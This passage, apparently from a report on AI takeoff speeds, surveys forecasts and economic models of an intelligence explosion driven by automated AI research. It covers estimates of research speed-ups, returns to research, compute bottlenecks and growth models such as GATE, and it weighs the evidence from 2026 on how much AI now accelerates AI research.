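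The jump is smaller than the 118 years suggest, because Kokotajlo and Lifland assume steep diminishing returns, with each step needing more work than the last. They measure accumulated research in years of work at the 2025 rate, and put the total at about 10 when AI matches the median researcher at a leading company. It then rises twelvefold, from about 11 at the superhuman coder to 129 at superintelligence.

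The human-only times are sensitive to small changes in the estimates behind them. The 19-year estimate, for example, assumes that five more years of work would turn an AI equal to the median researcher into one equal to the best. Those five years raise accumulated research from 10 years' worth to 15, an increase of 50 per cent. The next step is twice as large, so it requires two more increases of 50 per cent, from 15 to about 34. If the first improvement took ten years instead of five, the next step would take 60 years instead of 19. The 80 per cent range for the last step is 2.4 years to a million years, and the range for the arrival of superintelligence is June 2027 to after 2100.

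### Where the speed-ups come from

The first speed-up estimate is fairly cautious. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about a hundred times as fast. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next, so research as a whole speeds up much less. Concentrating computing power on the best project might speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Smaller experiments and less waste might each contribute a factor of 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments 1.1 to 1.5, with a small deduction because copies of one AI share blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply these factors to get 5.8, which they round down to 5.

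The same method gave 417 for the superhuman researcher. The forecasters thought this was too high and relied instead on two survey-based methods, which gave 26 and 24. In one survey, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would progress with a tenth of their computing power. The median answer was 60 per cent of their current speed, which the forecasters lowered to 40 per cent because work at the leading companies needs more computing power. In another, eight of the forecasters' friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best researcher there rather than the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times.

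The agreement between the two estimates, 26 and 24, is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods multiply by the same factor of 2.5, which the forecasters derived from the eight friends' answers. The second method starts from a survey that asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine thirty copies of every colleague, each working thirty times as fast. Their answers centred on a speed-up of only about 5. The forecasters doubled this to convert overall AI progress into software progress, then applied the factor of 2.5. Nobody has experience to draw on when answering such a question, and the speed-ups of 250 and 2,000 are extrapolated even further beyond experience. The forecast now carries a disclaimer that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

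Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes what a 2,500-fold speed-up would require. AI might choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have ruined half of them, and use a twenty-fifth of the computing power per experiment. The speed-up depends on all four improvements, each of which would be a remarkable achievement by itself.

The last step, from superintelligent researcher to superintelligence, takes 0.16 years, or about two months. According to Ord, better pretraining alone takes months, so the whole step might have to fit into less than one round of the loop. A fast enough sequence of smaller updates could avoid this problem, but applying a speed-up to a smooth flow of progress assumes that such a sequence is possible.

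### The forecasters' second attempt

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier forecast with a more elaborate model. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts a slower takeoff in its median case and gives a 38 per cent chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the earlier forecast's median.

In the old forecast, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 70 per cent as long as the one before. In the new median case, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before, if only research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) improves. If the growth exponent p is constant, these ratios correspond to p of about 1.5 and 0.74.

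Going from a speed-up of 5 to one of 2,000 takes about 8.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 30 per cent less time than the one before and the whole increase takes a year, the first doubling takes nearly four months. If the first doubling takes that long but each later one takes 20 per cent more time than the one before, the whole increase takes six years.

Most of this revision comes from one input, the rate at which AI's research taste improves as computing power and software get better. The group re-estimated it from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various other measures. Each doubling takes less time than the last in 38 per cent of the new simulations, and in 17 per cent the doubling time shrinks at least as fast as in the old forecast.

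The new model also lets computing power grow, so a takeoff that would have stalled on a fixed stock of chips can still reach superintelligence later. This makes extreme results in both directions less common. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, measures takeoff from the point when AI can replace a company's entire coding staff. With his inputs, the model gives a 26 per cent chance of superintelligence within a year and 43 per cent within three years. He raises these to 30 and 60 per cent, largely because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy.

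His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the model's estimate of takeoff speed less than its estimate of the takeoff date. He wrote at the time that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about the inputs, and that he expected little such evidence within the next year.

### How big before it hits the ceiling?

The forecasts above end at superintelligence, so they don't show how much further AI would improve or why it would stop. Research from Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, addresses this gap. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that software alone might drive an intelligence explosion, because feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025) then asked how large such an explosion would be in *How quick and big would a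 software intelligence explosion be?*.

They start when AI can fully automate AI research, and they draw three uncertain quantities at random:

- The initial speed-up, meaning how many times faster software improves once AI has taken over. The range is 2 to 32.
- The returns to software research, r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Progress accelerates on its own if r is above 1.
- The distance to the ceiling, where no further software improvement is possible. The range is 6 to 16 powers of ten in efficiency.

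They measure the result in years of AI progress at recent rates, counting improvements in both chips and software. One such year equals roughly a tenfold gain. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten would.

The 60 per cent figure depends little on acceleration. About half of recent progress has come from software, so a constant software speed-up of m yields m/2 years of total progress per year. Making three years of progress in one year therefore requires m to be above 6. If m is equally likely to fall in each doubling between 2 and 32, as in the simulation, the chance of that is 60 per cent. This calculation leaves out r, which slows progress in some runs and speeds it up in others, but it suggests that the headline result mostly reflects the guess about the initial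 speed-up.

The ceiling has more influence on the 20 per cent chance of more than ten years of progress. Ten years of progress requires a gain of ten powers of ten, and in 40 to 50 per cent of the runs, depending on how the range is weighted, the ceiling is too low to allow that, however strong the feedback. The range came from asking various people how much more efficient than a human brain AI could become, then having others review the answers. In a discussion of the paper, the author who replied to critics agreed that it was "totally fair" to call the range much too narrow and to put more probability on really dramatic explosions. The estimate for more than ten years is therefore less reliable than the estimate for more than three.

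Davidson and Eth also co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Concern about an intelligence explosion now extends to the field's mainstream, but the authors' prominence is not evidence about r. The title is also conditional, and people who agree that an explosion deserves study can hold very different views of its speed. Clark's forecast of AI that builds its own successor, for instance, is about when a takeoff could start, not how long it would last.

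### Experiments that can't be hurried

Luuk argues that intelligence can speed up only part of discovery. A more intelligent researcher picks better hypotheses, but somebody still has to test them, and intelligence can't speed up a test in the physical world. For example, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012.

In his simulation, an agent looks for improvements among many candidates, most of them useless. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction q of the candidates are useful, the chance of a useful pick is

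β + (1 − β)·q

The ratio of a superintelligent agent's chance (β = 0.9) to a regular agent's (β = 0.1) approaches 9 as q approaches zero and is never higher. When most candidates are useful, the two agents do about equally well because there are few bad ideas to avoid.

| Setting | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with approval gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
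| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with approval gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

The middle columns show the average time to complete all available improvements, where a digital test takes 1 unit of time and a physical test takes 100. The approval gates represent requirements such as a second person's signature. In the digital setting, they make ten steps take twenty times as long. This slows the superintelligent agent by a factor of almost five and the regular agent by a factor of only 1.6, because the regular agent was already wasting most of its time.

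Luuk argues that this creates a dilemma for believers in a fast takeoff. Intelligence gives a large advantage only when the search is hard, but a hard search in the physical world needs slow tests. Progress can therefore remain slow in absolute terms even after a large speed-up.

The figure of 9 shouldn't be used as a limit on real AI, because it is the ratio of two assumed values of β, and nobody has measured β for human scientists. Comparing the superintelligent agent with one whose β is 0.009 raises the limit to 100. The agents also don't improve themselves in the sense that matters for a takeoff, since β and the time per test stay the same throughout a run. Luuk regards the simulation's tree of discoveries, in which one finding makes others testable, as recursive self-improvement in miniature. He acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that the simulation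 leaves this out.

The best reply is that AI research is itself largely digital. Its experiments are training runs and evaluations, which need chips and electricity but no laboratory animals or particle accelerators. Luuk accepts that a fast loop is possible in purely digital domains. That exception covers the kind of software explosion Davidson and Houlden describe, at least until it runs short of computing power.

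The objection is still partly right, because a training run is also a test that takes time. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this kind of delay when they convert a hundredfold speed-up in coding into a fivefold speed-up in research. They allow less for it at the later stages, where the objection would weaken their forecast most.

The bottleneck argument applies fully once an AI's work depends on steps outside a computer. If clinical trials of fixed length take up 60 per cent of the time needed to develop a drug, an AI that did everything else instantly would make development only 1.7 times as fast. Someone who accepts both this argument and the argument for a fast takeoff would simulate a large, brief shock to AI capability and a smaller, slower one to medicine or manufacturing.

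### The arguments as shocks

In the table below, entries in italics are conversions and the others are the authors' own. Two of the conversions need explaining.

More than three years of progress in one year is a pulse, but only part of that progress is a gain over the previous trend, because AI software alone would have become about three times as efficient in that year anyway. A thousandfold gain therefore leaves AI software about 300 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, and a 10-billion-fold gain leaves it about 3 billion times as efficient.

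*AI 2027* stops its forecast at superintelligence and gives no ceiling on progress, so a modeller whose simulation runs for longer also has to add one. They could borrow the ceiling from Davidson and Houlden, but they would have to convert the units. *AI 2027* measures progress in human-only years, which yield less as research becomes harder, whereas Davidson and Houlden use years of progress at recent rates, each equal to the same tenfold gain.

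| Position | Size | Duration | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in 2008 | From a critical point to superintelligence; *a level shock to AI capability* | Weeks or less | *For the modeller to choose* |
| Bostrom's fast takeoff | From human level to superintelligence; *a level shock to AI capability* | Minutes, hours or days | *Recalcitrance rising faster than optimisation power* |
| Hanson | World output doubles every few weeks or months; *a growth-rate shock to all regions* | *Lasting* | *The next change in the pattern of growth* |
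| Christiano's slow takeoff | World output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one; *eightfold in total if p = 2* | *Seven years if p = 2* | *For the modeller to choose* |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Research speed-up rises from 5 to 2,000; *118 human-only years of research* | About one year | *For the modeller to choose* |
| AI Futures Project, with Lifland's odds | From fully automated coding to superintelligence | Under one year (30%), under three years (60%) | The limits of intelligence, or a shortage of computing power |
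| Davidson and Houlden | More than 3 years of progress (60%) or more than 10 (20%); *a pulse that leaves software over 300 times, or over 3 billion times, as efficient as on the old path* | Under one year | A ceiling 6 to 16 powers of ten above the start |
| Luuk, for physical technology | Search at most 9 times as efficient, with no change in the time per test | Months to years per breakthrough | *No separate end; tests and approvals limit the pace throughout* |

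## What does the evidence to date say about the size of the jump?

Arguments for a fast takeoff base their estimates of the speed-up largely on surveys and judgement. Some of the underlying quantities have been measured, at least roughly, including how much AI now helps researchers and how much progress extra research effort has produced in the past. Much of the recent data comes from the AI companies themselves.

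### Where the 15 per cent threshold comes from

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from the results of many benchmarks. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

The return to research, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, counting all research inputs and not just labour. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. The last factor is about 6.5, because models trained with 2.7 times as much computing power score about 6.5 points higher, and the calculation treats better algorithms as equivalent to more computing power. The middle factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent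 per index point. One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The estimate of the actual gain, 9 per cent per point, comes from a single comparison. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, which Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos Preview model, its staff said that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9 per cent per point. An average equal to the threshold rate would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

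Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures how much faster people do their own tasks, and labour is only one input to research. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2 to 4 per cent per point.

But an average over 16 points can hide a steep rise. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, but they have no measurements that separate the early points from the late ones.

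The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. The table shows the threshold under other estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite, assuming research effort still triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 42% |
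| 2.5 times | Pretraining at the frontier | 18% |
| 3 times | Pretraining (the value used) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 7% |

The highest estimate lowers the threshold to a gain of 9 per cent per point, while faster growth in research effort raises it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If running these models made up 5 per cent of research spending and grew at that rate, the threshold would be about 21 per cent.

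Cunningham and colleagues also describe another way to estimate the gain per point, which suggests a smaller number. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3, which reflects the extent to which more capable AI can substitute for a larger quantity of AI. Even with a factor of 0.3, companies would have to spend about half of their research budgets on running AI researchers for the gain to reach 15 per cent. Nobody outside the companies knows the current share.

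In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They also say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Other researchers have estimated r from the history of particular fields, usually by comparing how fast software efficiency and the research workforce grew. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli estimates that each year AI became about 2.5 times as efficient while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. This gives an r of 1.07.

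He compares this with earlier work, including a study of computer chess by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) and Ho and Whitfill's (2025) estimates for several areas of AI. The last column below converts each central estimate into the time until software progress is ten times as fast as today. This assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, that λ is 1, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, the recent pace according to Chan and colleagues.

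| Source | Field | r | Range | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Never |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 7.6 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 3.1 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2.5 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.2 years |

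Most of the central estimates are above 1, but every range except the last includes values below 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes from the work of Erdil and colleagues that returns to software research may be high enough for runaway growth, but that the evidence isn't conclusive.

An r slightly above 1 doesn't produce a fast takeoff. If r is 1.07, software efficiency would have to double about 51 times, a gain of 15 powers of ten, before progress was ten times as fast. That gain is close to the top of Davidson and Houlden's range for the ceiling on software progress, so software might reach its ceiling before progress became that fast.

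Chan and colleagues get a tenfold pace in about 17 months, from an average r of about 1.4. But their average λ is 1.40, above the usual maximum of 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, reaching that pace would take about 23 months. With λ at 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, it would take at least about eight months, however high r is. A faster takeoff requires AI to speed up research considerably on the day it takes over, and estimates of r provide no evidence about that.

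The second condition in Tadepalli's model is that AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. He estimates this speed from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes with a 50 per cent success rate, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the required 1, though its range extends down to 0.60. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of his random draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

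The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion happens in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

Existing measurements of this rate differ widely. The cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, after allowing for better hardware, falls by a factor of 3.2 a year. But when Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, they found that most of the progress between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The rest was only about 9 per cent a year. Dividing each figure by the growth in staff gives an r of about 1.4 and 0.1 respectively. The low figure suggests that models of a software explosion on fixed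 hardware may overstate its speed if they extrapolate from past progress, because much of that progress might not have happened without larger training runs.

Chan and colleagues list other biases. Some would make estimates of r too low. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. Other biases could make the estimates too high or too low, such as using the number of published authors to measure research labour. Economists have tested these equations mainly in fields that grow by a few per cent a year, so it is unclear whether they still hold when the number of AI researchers multiplies within months.

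### Can more research labour replace computing power?

The estimates above assume that a growing number of AI researchers can keep making progress on a fixed stock of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tests this by estimating the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can make up for a lack of chips. If it is below 1, chips eventually limit progress, and a software explosion would need each discovery to make the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

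Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution from how the companies responded to prices. Over the decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The elasticity is above 1 if computing power per employee rises by more than 1 per cent whenever wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power. Their estimate is 2.58, so computing power and researchers are good substitutes.

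The second version of their model counts experiments instead of raw computing power. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, experiments get more expensive as those models grow. The companies' training runs grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose relative to wages, even though computing power became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, as we'd expect if labour couldn't replace it. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

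The data can't show which version is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This is a particular problem for the second version, which holds training computing fixed. Research computing then can't vary either, so the estimate depends entirely on headcount.

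A constant error in the ratio would do no harm, but a change in the ratio over time could. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate from Epoch AI, that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs.

Whitfill and Wu say their results are qualitatively similar in all their robustness checks. But when they calculate computing prices differently, the first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold.

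If the elasticity σ is below 1, the size of the bottleneck is easy to calculate. Let s be computing power's share of research spending. With a fixed stock of chips, even unlimited research labour can raise effective research effort by a factor of at most

(1/s)^(σ/(1−σ))

If s is two-thirds, the limit is 1.5 when σ is 0.5 and about 5 when σ is 0.8. Both are far below the 2,000-fold speed-up in *AI 2027*. The limit would rise if AI got better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Whitfill and Wu's second model includes such predictions but holds their quality constant.

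### The record of 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best independent measure of the overall pace. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Epoch AI dates a faster trend from early 2024. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Epoch AI's later data, up to September 2026, show a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

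The index's growth has therefore sped up once and been roughly linear since. It sped up roughly a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, so automated research is unlikely to have been the cause. Each 2.7-fold increase in computing power corresponds to 6.5 points, so a rise of 15 points a year is equivalent to about a tenfold increase in computing power each year.

In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview appeared to break this trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* is named for the apparent jump, which would put Anthropic about six months ahead of schedule. The article cautions that the model may have been unusually large, in which case progress could return to a slower pace, and that Anthropic's internal benchmark results may have given it a higher score than an independent test would have. Todd also warns against relying on a single data point that might reflect a temporary increase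 in training compute.

METR later found a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, which makes a one-off less likely for that company. The finding doesn't show an acceleration across the industry. If the best models had all sped up that much, the index would have shown it.

Anthropic has also measured how much of its own research AI carries out. It divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of the work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Tadepalli couldn't use these data in his calibration because Anthropic published only the totals.

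A share of 26 per cent sounds as if it should have transformed the pace of research, but the remaining 74 per cent limits its effect. In Tadepalli's model, automating a share α of tasks can multiply research capacity by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ now describes how easily one research task can substitute for another. With his value of 0.61, unlimited AI labour on 26 per cent of the tasks would at most roughly double research capacity. A tenfold increase would require about 59 per cent automation, and a 2,000-fold increase about 95 per cent. The limit is quite sensitive to σ, however. For 26 per cent automation, it is 1.35 times if tasks can't substitute for each other at all and nearly 6 times if σ is 0.83.

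Anthropic assessed that AI had not doubled the company's overall rate of progress. It estimated that doubling it would take about a fortyfold increase in productivity, roughly ten times the increase it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate. It estimates that making all research staff about five times as fast would be enough to double overall progress, and that a fortyfold speed-up would achieve much more.

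This disagreement matters more than the survey result. If Redwood Research's conversion is right, a true fourfold gain would already nearly double progress, so the steady capability index would be a reason to doubt the survey. If Anthropic's conversion is right, the survey could be correct and the gain could still have no visible effect on the index. But Anthropic's number is right only if there are severe bottlenecks in the rest of research, such as waiting for experiments, and people who accept it should also expect those bottlenecks to limit later, more capable systems.

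### Are sudden jumps common in the history of technology?

A modeller might instead take the size of the jump from history. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for technological trends that suddenly rose far above their previous course. It measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate. Jumps of 10 to 100 years counted as moderate, and jumps of at least 100 years as large.

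AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump, and 15 contained a large one. But many of the trends before the jumps were too unclear for the jumps to mean much. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), which covered 37 trends, reported ten events that were both large and clearly outside the previous trend, including the Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC. It also reported five clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years.

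AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain large jumps, so these proportions aren't a fair base rate for AI. It describes the result as at most a loose upper bound on how often such jumps occur. The proportions also aren't yearly probabilities. To get a hazard rate, a modeller would have to divide the number of jumps by the years of history covered, which differ greatly between trends.

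Measuring jumps in years of progress causes a bigger problem, because the same number of years can mean very different gains. If a technology improves by 1 per cent a year, a jump of 100 years makes it 2.7 times as good. If AI software triples in efficiency every year, a jump of only ten years makes it about 59,000 times as efficient, and a jump of 100 years would take it far beyond the highest ceiling that Davidson and Houlden consider. A "large" jump is therefore easy in a slow-moving field and probably impossible in AI software. The Mythos jump, at about six months, is a twentieth of the ten years that AI Impacts would count as moderate.

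The history is still evidence that technology can jump, but it doesn't justify multiplying AI capability by the equivalent of a century's progress.

### What kind of shock does the evidence allow?

For a simulation that starts now, the evidence best supports a growth-rate shock that makes AI progress up to about twice as fast. This is roughly what METR found at Anthropic, and it fits the limit on research capacity at 26 per cent automation. The largest sudden jump that any recent evidence supports is a level shock worth about half a year of progress. Both shocks apply to AI capability, not to economy-wide productivity.

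The evidence is also compatible with a self-sustaining acceleration. A modeller could set r between about 0.8 and 1.9, let the growth equation run up to a ceiling, and have a shortage of computing power end the acceleration early in some runs. The results would range from a loop that fades out to progress ten times as fast within about 15 months. A takeoff lasting weeks lies outside this range, but the data don't exclude it, because they come from a period when people still did most of the research.

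Forecasters gave modest odds for a related outcome. In an August 2025 METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8 per cent.

A rise in the capability index wouldn't be enough to show that a self-sustaining acceleration had begun, because the companies' computing power is growing too. The clearest sign would be algorithmic efficiency doubling in less and less time while growth in chips and staff held steady or slowed. The evidence would be more convincing if several companies showed the same pattern and controlled experiments found that each new index point raised research output by more than 15 per cent. Todd also suggests watching the price of computing power. If algorithms improve faster than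 the supply of chips grows, each chip can do more valuable work, and companies should be willing to pay more to rent it.

Companies already hold much of the necessary data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the computing power used to train recent models, their research spending on people, experiments and AI labour, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They also suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing power, which would answer Whitfill and Wu's question much more directly than ten years of price data. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the currently available information as patchy and almost all voluntarily disclosed, and warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

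Even with good data, it would take time to tell how large the jump is. On Chan and colleagues' central path, software progress is about 1.7 times as fast after eight months, which is no larger than the speed-up METR has already found at Anthropic, where people were still running the research.

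## What happens when a model generates the takeoff itself?

A modeller can write the feedback into the equations instead of picking the size and length of the jump. Three well-known models do this, and all of them track effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Software that needs half the computation for the same result therefore counts as much as twice the chips. The models differ in what makes effective compute grow faster. In Tom Davidson's model, AI takes over research tasks; in Epoch AI's GATE, a richer economy pays for more chips and research; and in the AI Futures Model, AI gets better at choosing experiments.

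### From a fifth of the work to all of it

Davidson's model builds on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and when somebody would be able to afford it. Her median date was 2050. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) kept the computing requirement but added the work that less capable AI could do before that requirement is met.

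The AI Futures Project summarises the mechanism, which amounts to a loop with four steps:

1. Companies train AI on a certain amount of effective compute, which determines the share of tasks it can perform.
2. Some of these tasks belong to research on chips and software. The share that AI can do, the computing power available to run it and the computing power left for experiments together determine how much research gets done.
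3. Research makes software more efficient, although each gain is harder to achieve than the one before.
4. More efficient software raises effective compute, so the next AI can perform a larger share of the tasks.

Money adds a second loop, because AI that can do more of the economy's work justifies bigger budgets for chips and research.

Davidson measures takeoff from when AI can do 20 per cent of human work, weighted by economic value, to when it can do all of it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicts that this will take about three years and that significantly superhuman AI will follow within another year.

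The length of this takeoff depends on how much more effective compute full automation requires than 20 per cent automation does, and on how quickly effective compute grows in between. Call the gap G, in powers of ten, and suppose the pace rises steadily from v₀ to v₁ powers of ten a year as AI crosses it. The crossing then takes

G·ln(v₁/v₀) / (v₁ − v₀)

years. At a constant tenfold gain a year, roughly the recent pace, a gap of 10,000 takes four years. It takes 2.2 years if the pace has tripled by the end, and about one year if it has risen tenfold. The length is proportional to G, so a gap of a million would add half to each of these figures.

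Nobody has observed the gap, because nobody has built AI that can do all human work. The *GATE* paper takes the concept from Davidson, names the gap as the main influence on the speed of automation, and lets users try a wide range of values for it because its value is so uncertain.

The predicted date is also sensitive to the model's inputs. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that newer data move the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The same data would shorten the takeoff, because AI would cross any given gap sooner. Epoch AI, which coded the model for Davidson, later released a website where users can test such changes (*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*).

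### How GATE turns money into automation

GATE starts with spending. Companies can buy chips or pay for research on better chips and software. For software, the equation is

growth rate of S = θ·S^(−φ)·I^λ

where S is software efficiency, I is yearly research spending and θ is a constant that fits today's pace. A further factor reduces growth to zero as S approaches a ceiling. With the values that the paper's text derives, λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.32, doubling the research budget raises the growth rate by only 10 per cent, and each doubling of efficiency lowers it by 20 per cent.

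With these two numbers, GATE cannot produce a software explosion. The model begins in 2025 with $5 billion a year of software research and efficiency growing at 70 per cent a year. To make software 100 times as efficient within a year, the research budget would have to exceed a million trillion dollars, more than 10,000 times world output. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) therefore treats such an explosion as impossible in GATE, since the whole economy would have to grow at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000 per cent a year.

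In GATE, a dollar of research also buys the same amount of progress no matter how capable AI has become, so AI can't speed up AI research directly the way it does in Davidson's model. Instead, it raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more research. The ceiling on software efficiency is also low. The GATE paper gives the default as 10,000 times today's efficiency in a table and 100,000 times in its text, whereas Davidson and Houlden's range for a software explosion starts at a million times.

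Chips have their own brake. Producing many of them quickly raises the cost of each one, as Epoch AI explains in the model's documentation. If companies add chips at a yearly rate of x times the existing stock, the price per chip, relative to its price without any hurry, is

((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χ·a·x)

where a is two years by default and χ controls how steeply costs rise. The paper allows values of χ from 3 to 5, with 4 as the default.

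| Chips added in a year, relative to the existing stock | χ = 3 | χ = 4 | χ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (enough to replace worn-out chips) | 1.7 times the price | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 10 | 24 |
| 3 | 19 | 100 | 560 |

Anyone who expects to need a lot of chips in ten years' time should therefore start buying now and spread the purchases out.

The share of tasks that AI can perform stays at its initial level until effective compute enters the gap below the amount required for full automation. It then rises linearly with each further tenfold increase in compute. Using more computation on each task can compensate for a smaller training run. In one example from the paper, using a hundred times as much computation per task has the same effect as a training run ten times as large. This substitution has a limit, so the hardest tasks still need a larger training run.

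### Why partial automation already speeds up growth

AI workers and human workers then produce output together with ordinary capital. Tasks complement each other, so the ones that only people can do hold back the rest. With GATE's default settings, if AI labour is unlimited on a share f of tasks and everybody moves to the remaining ones, the economy's effective labour rises by a factor of

(1 − f)^(−2.54)

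This is 2.5 at 30 per cent automation and 3.7 at 40 per cent. Output rises less, because it is proportional to effective labour to the power 0.65 with the capital stock fixed.

Potlogea and Ho report that annual growth in GATE's default run may exceed 20 per cent when AI can do just 30 per cent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 per cent, their threshold for "explosive", requires automating 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. The run reaches 23 per cent growth in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely in reality.

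The model has three optional frictions meant to slow growth. One reduces the returns to research tenfold, because companies can't capture all the benefits of what they discover. Another makes investors uncertain, with a 50 per cent chance that automation will stop at 30 per cent of tasks. The last prevents workers from ever changing tasks. With all three, growth is still 12 per cent when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. Even with much stronger bottlenecks between tasks, growth usually still accelerates a lot.

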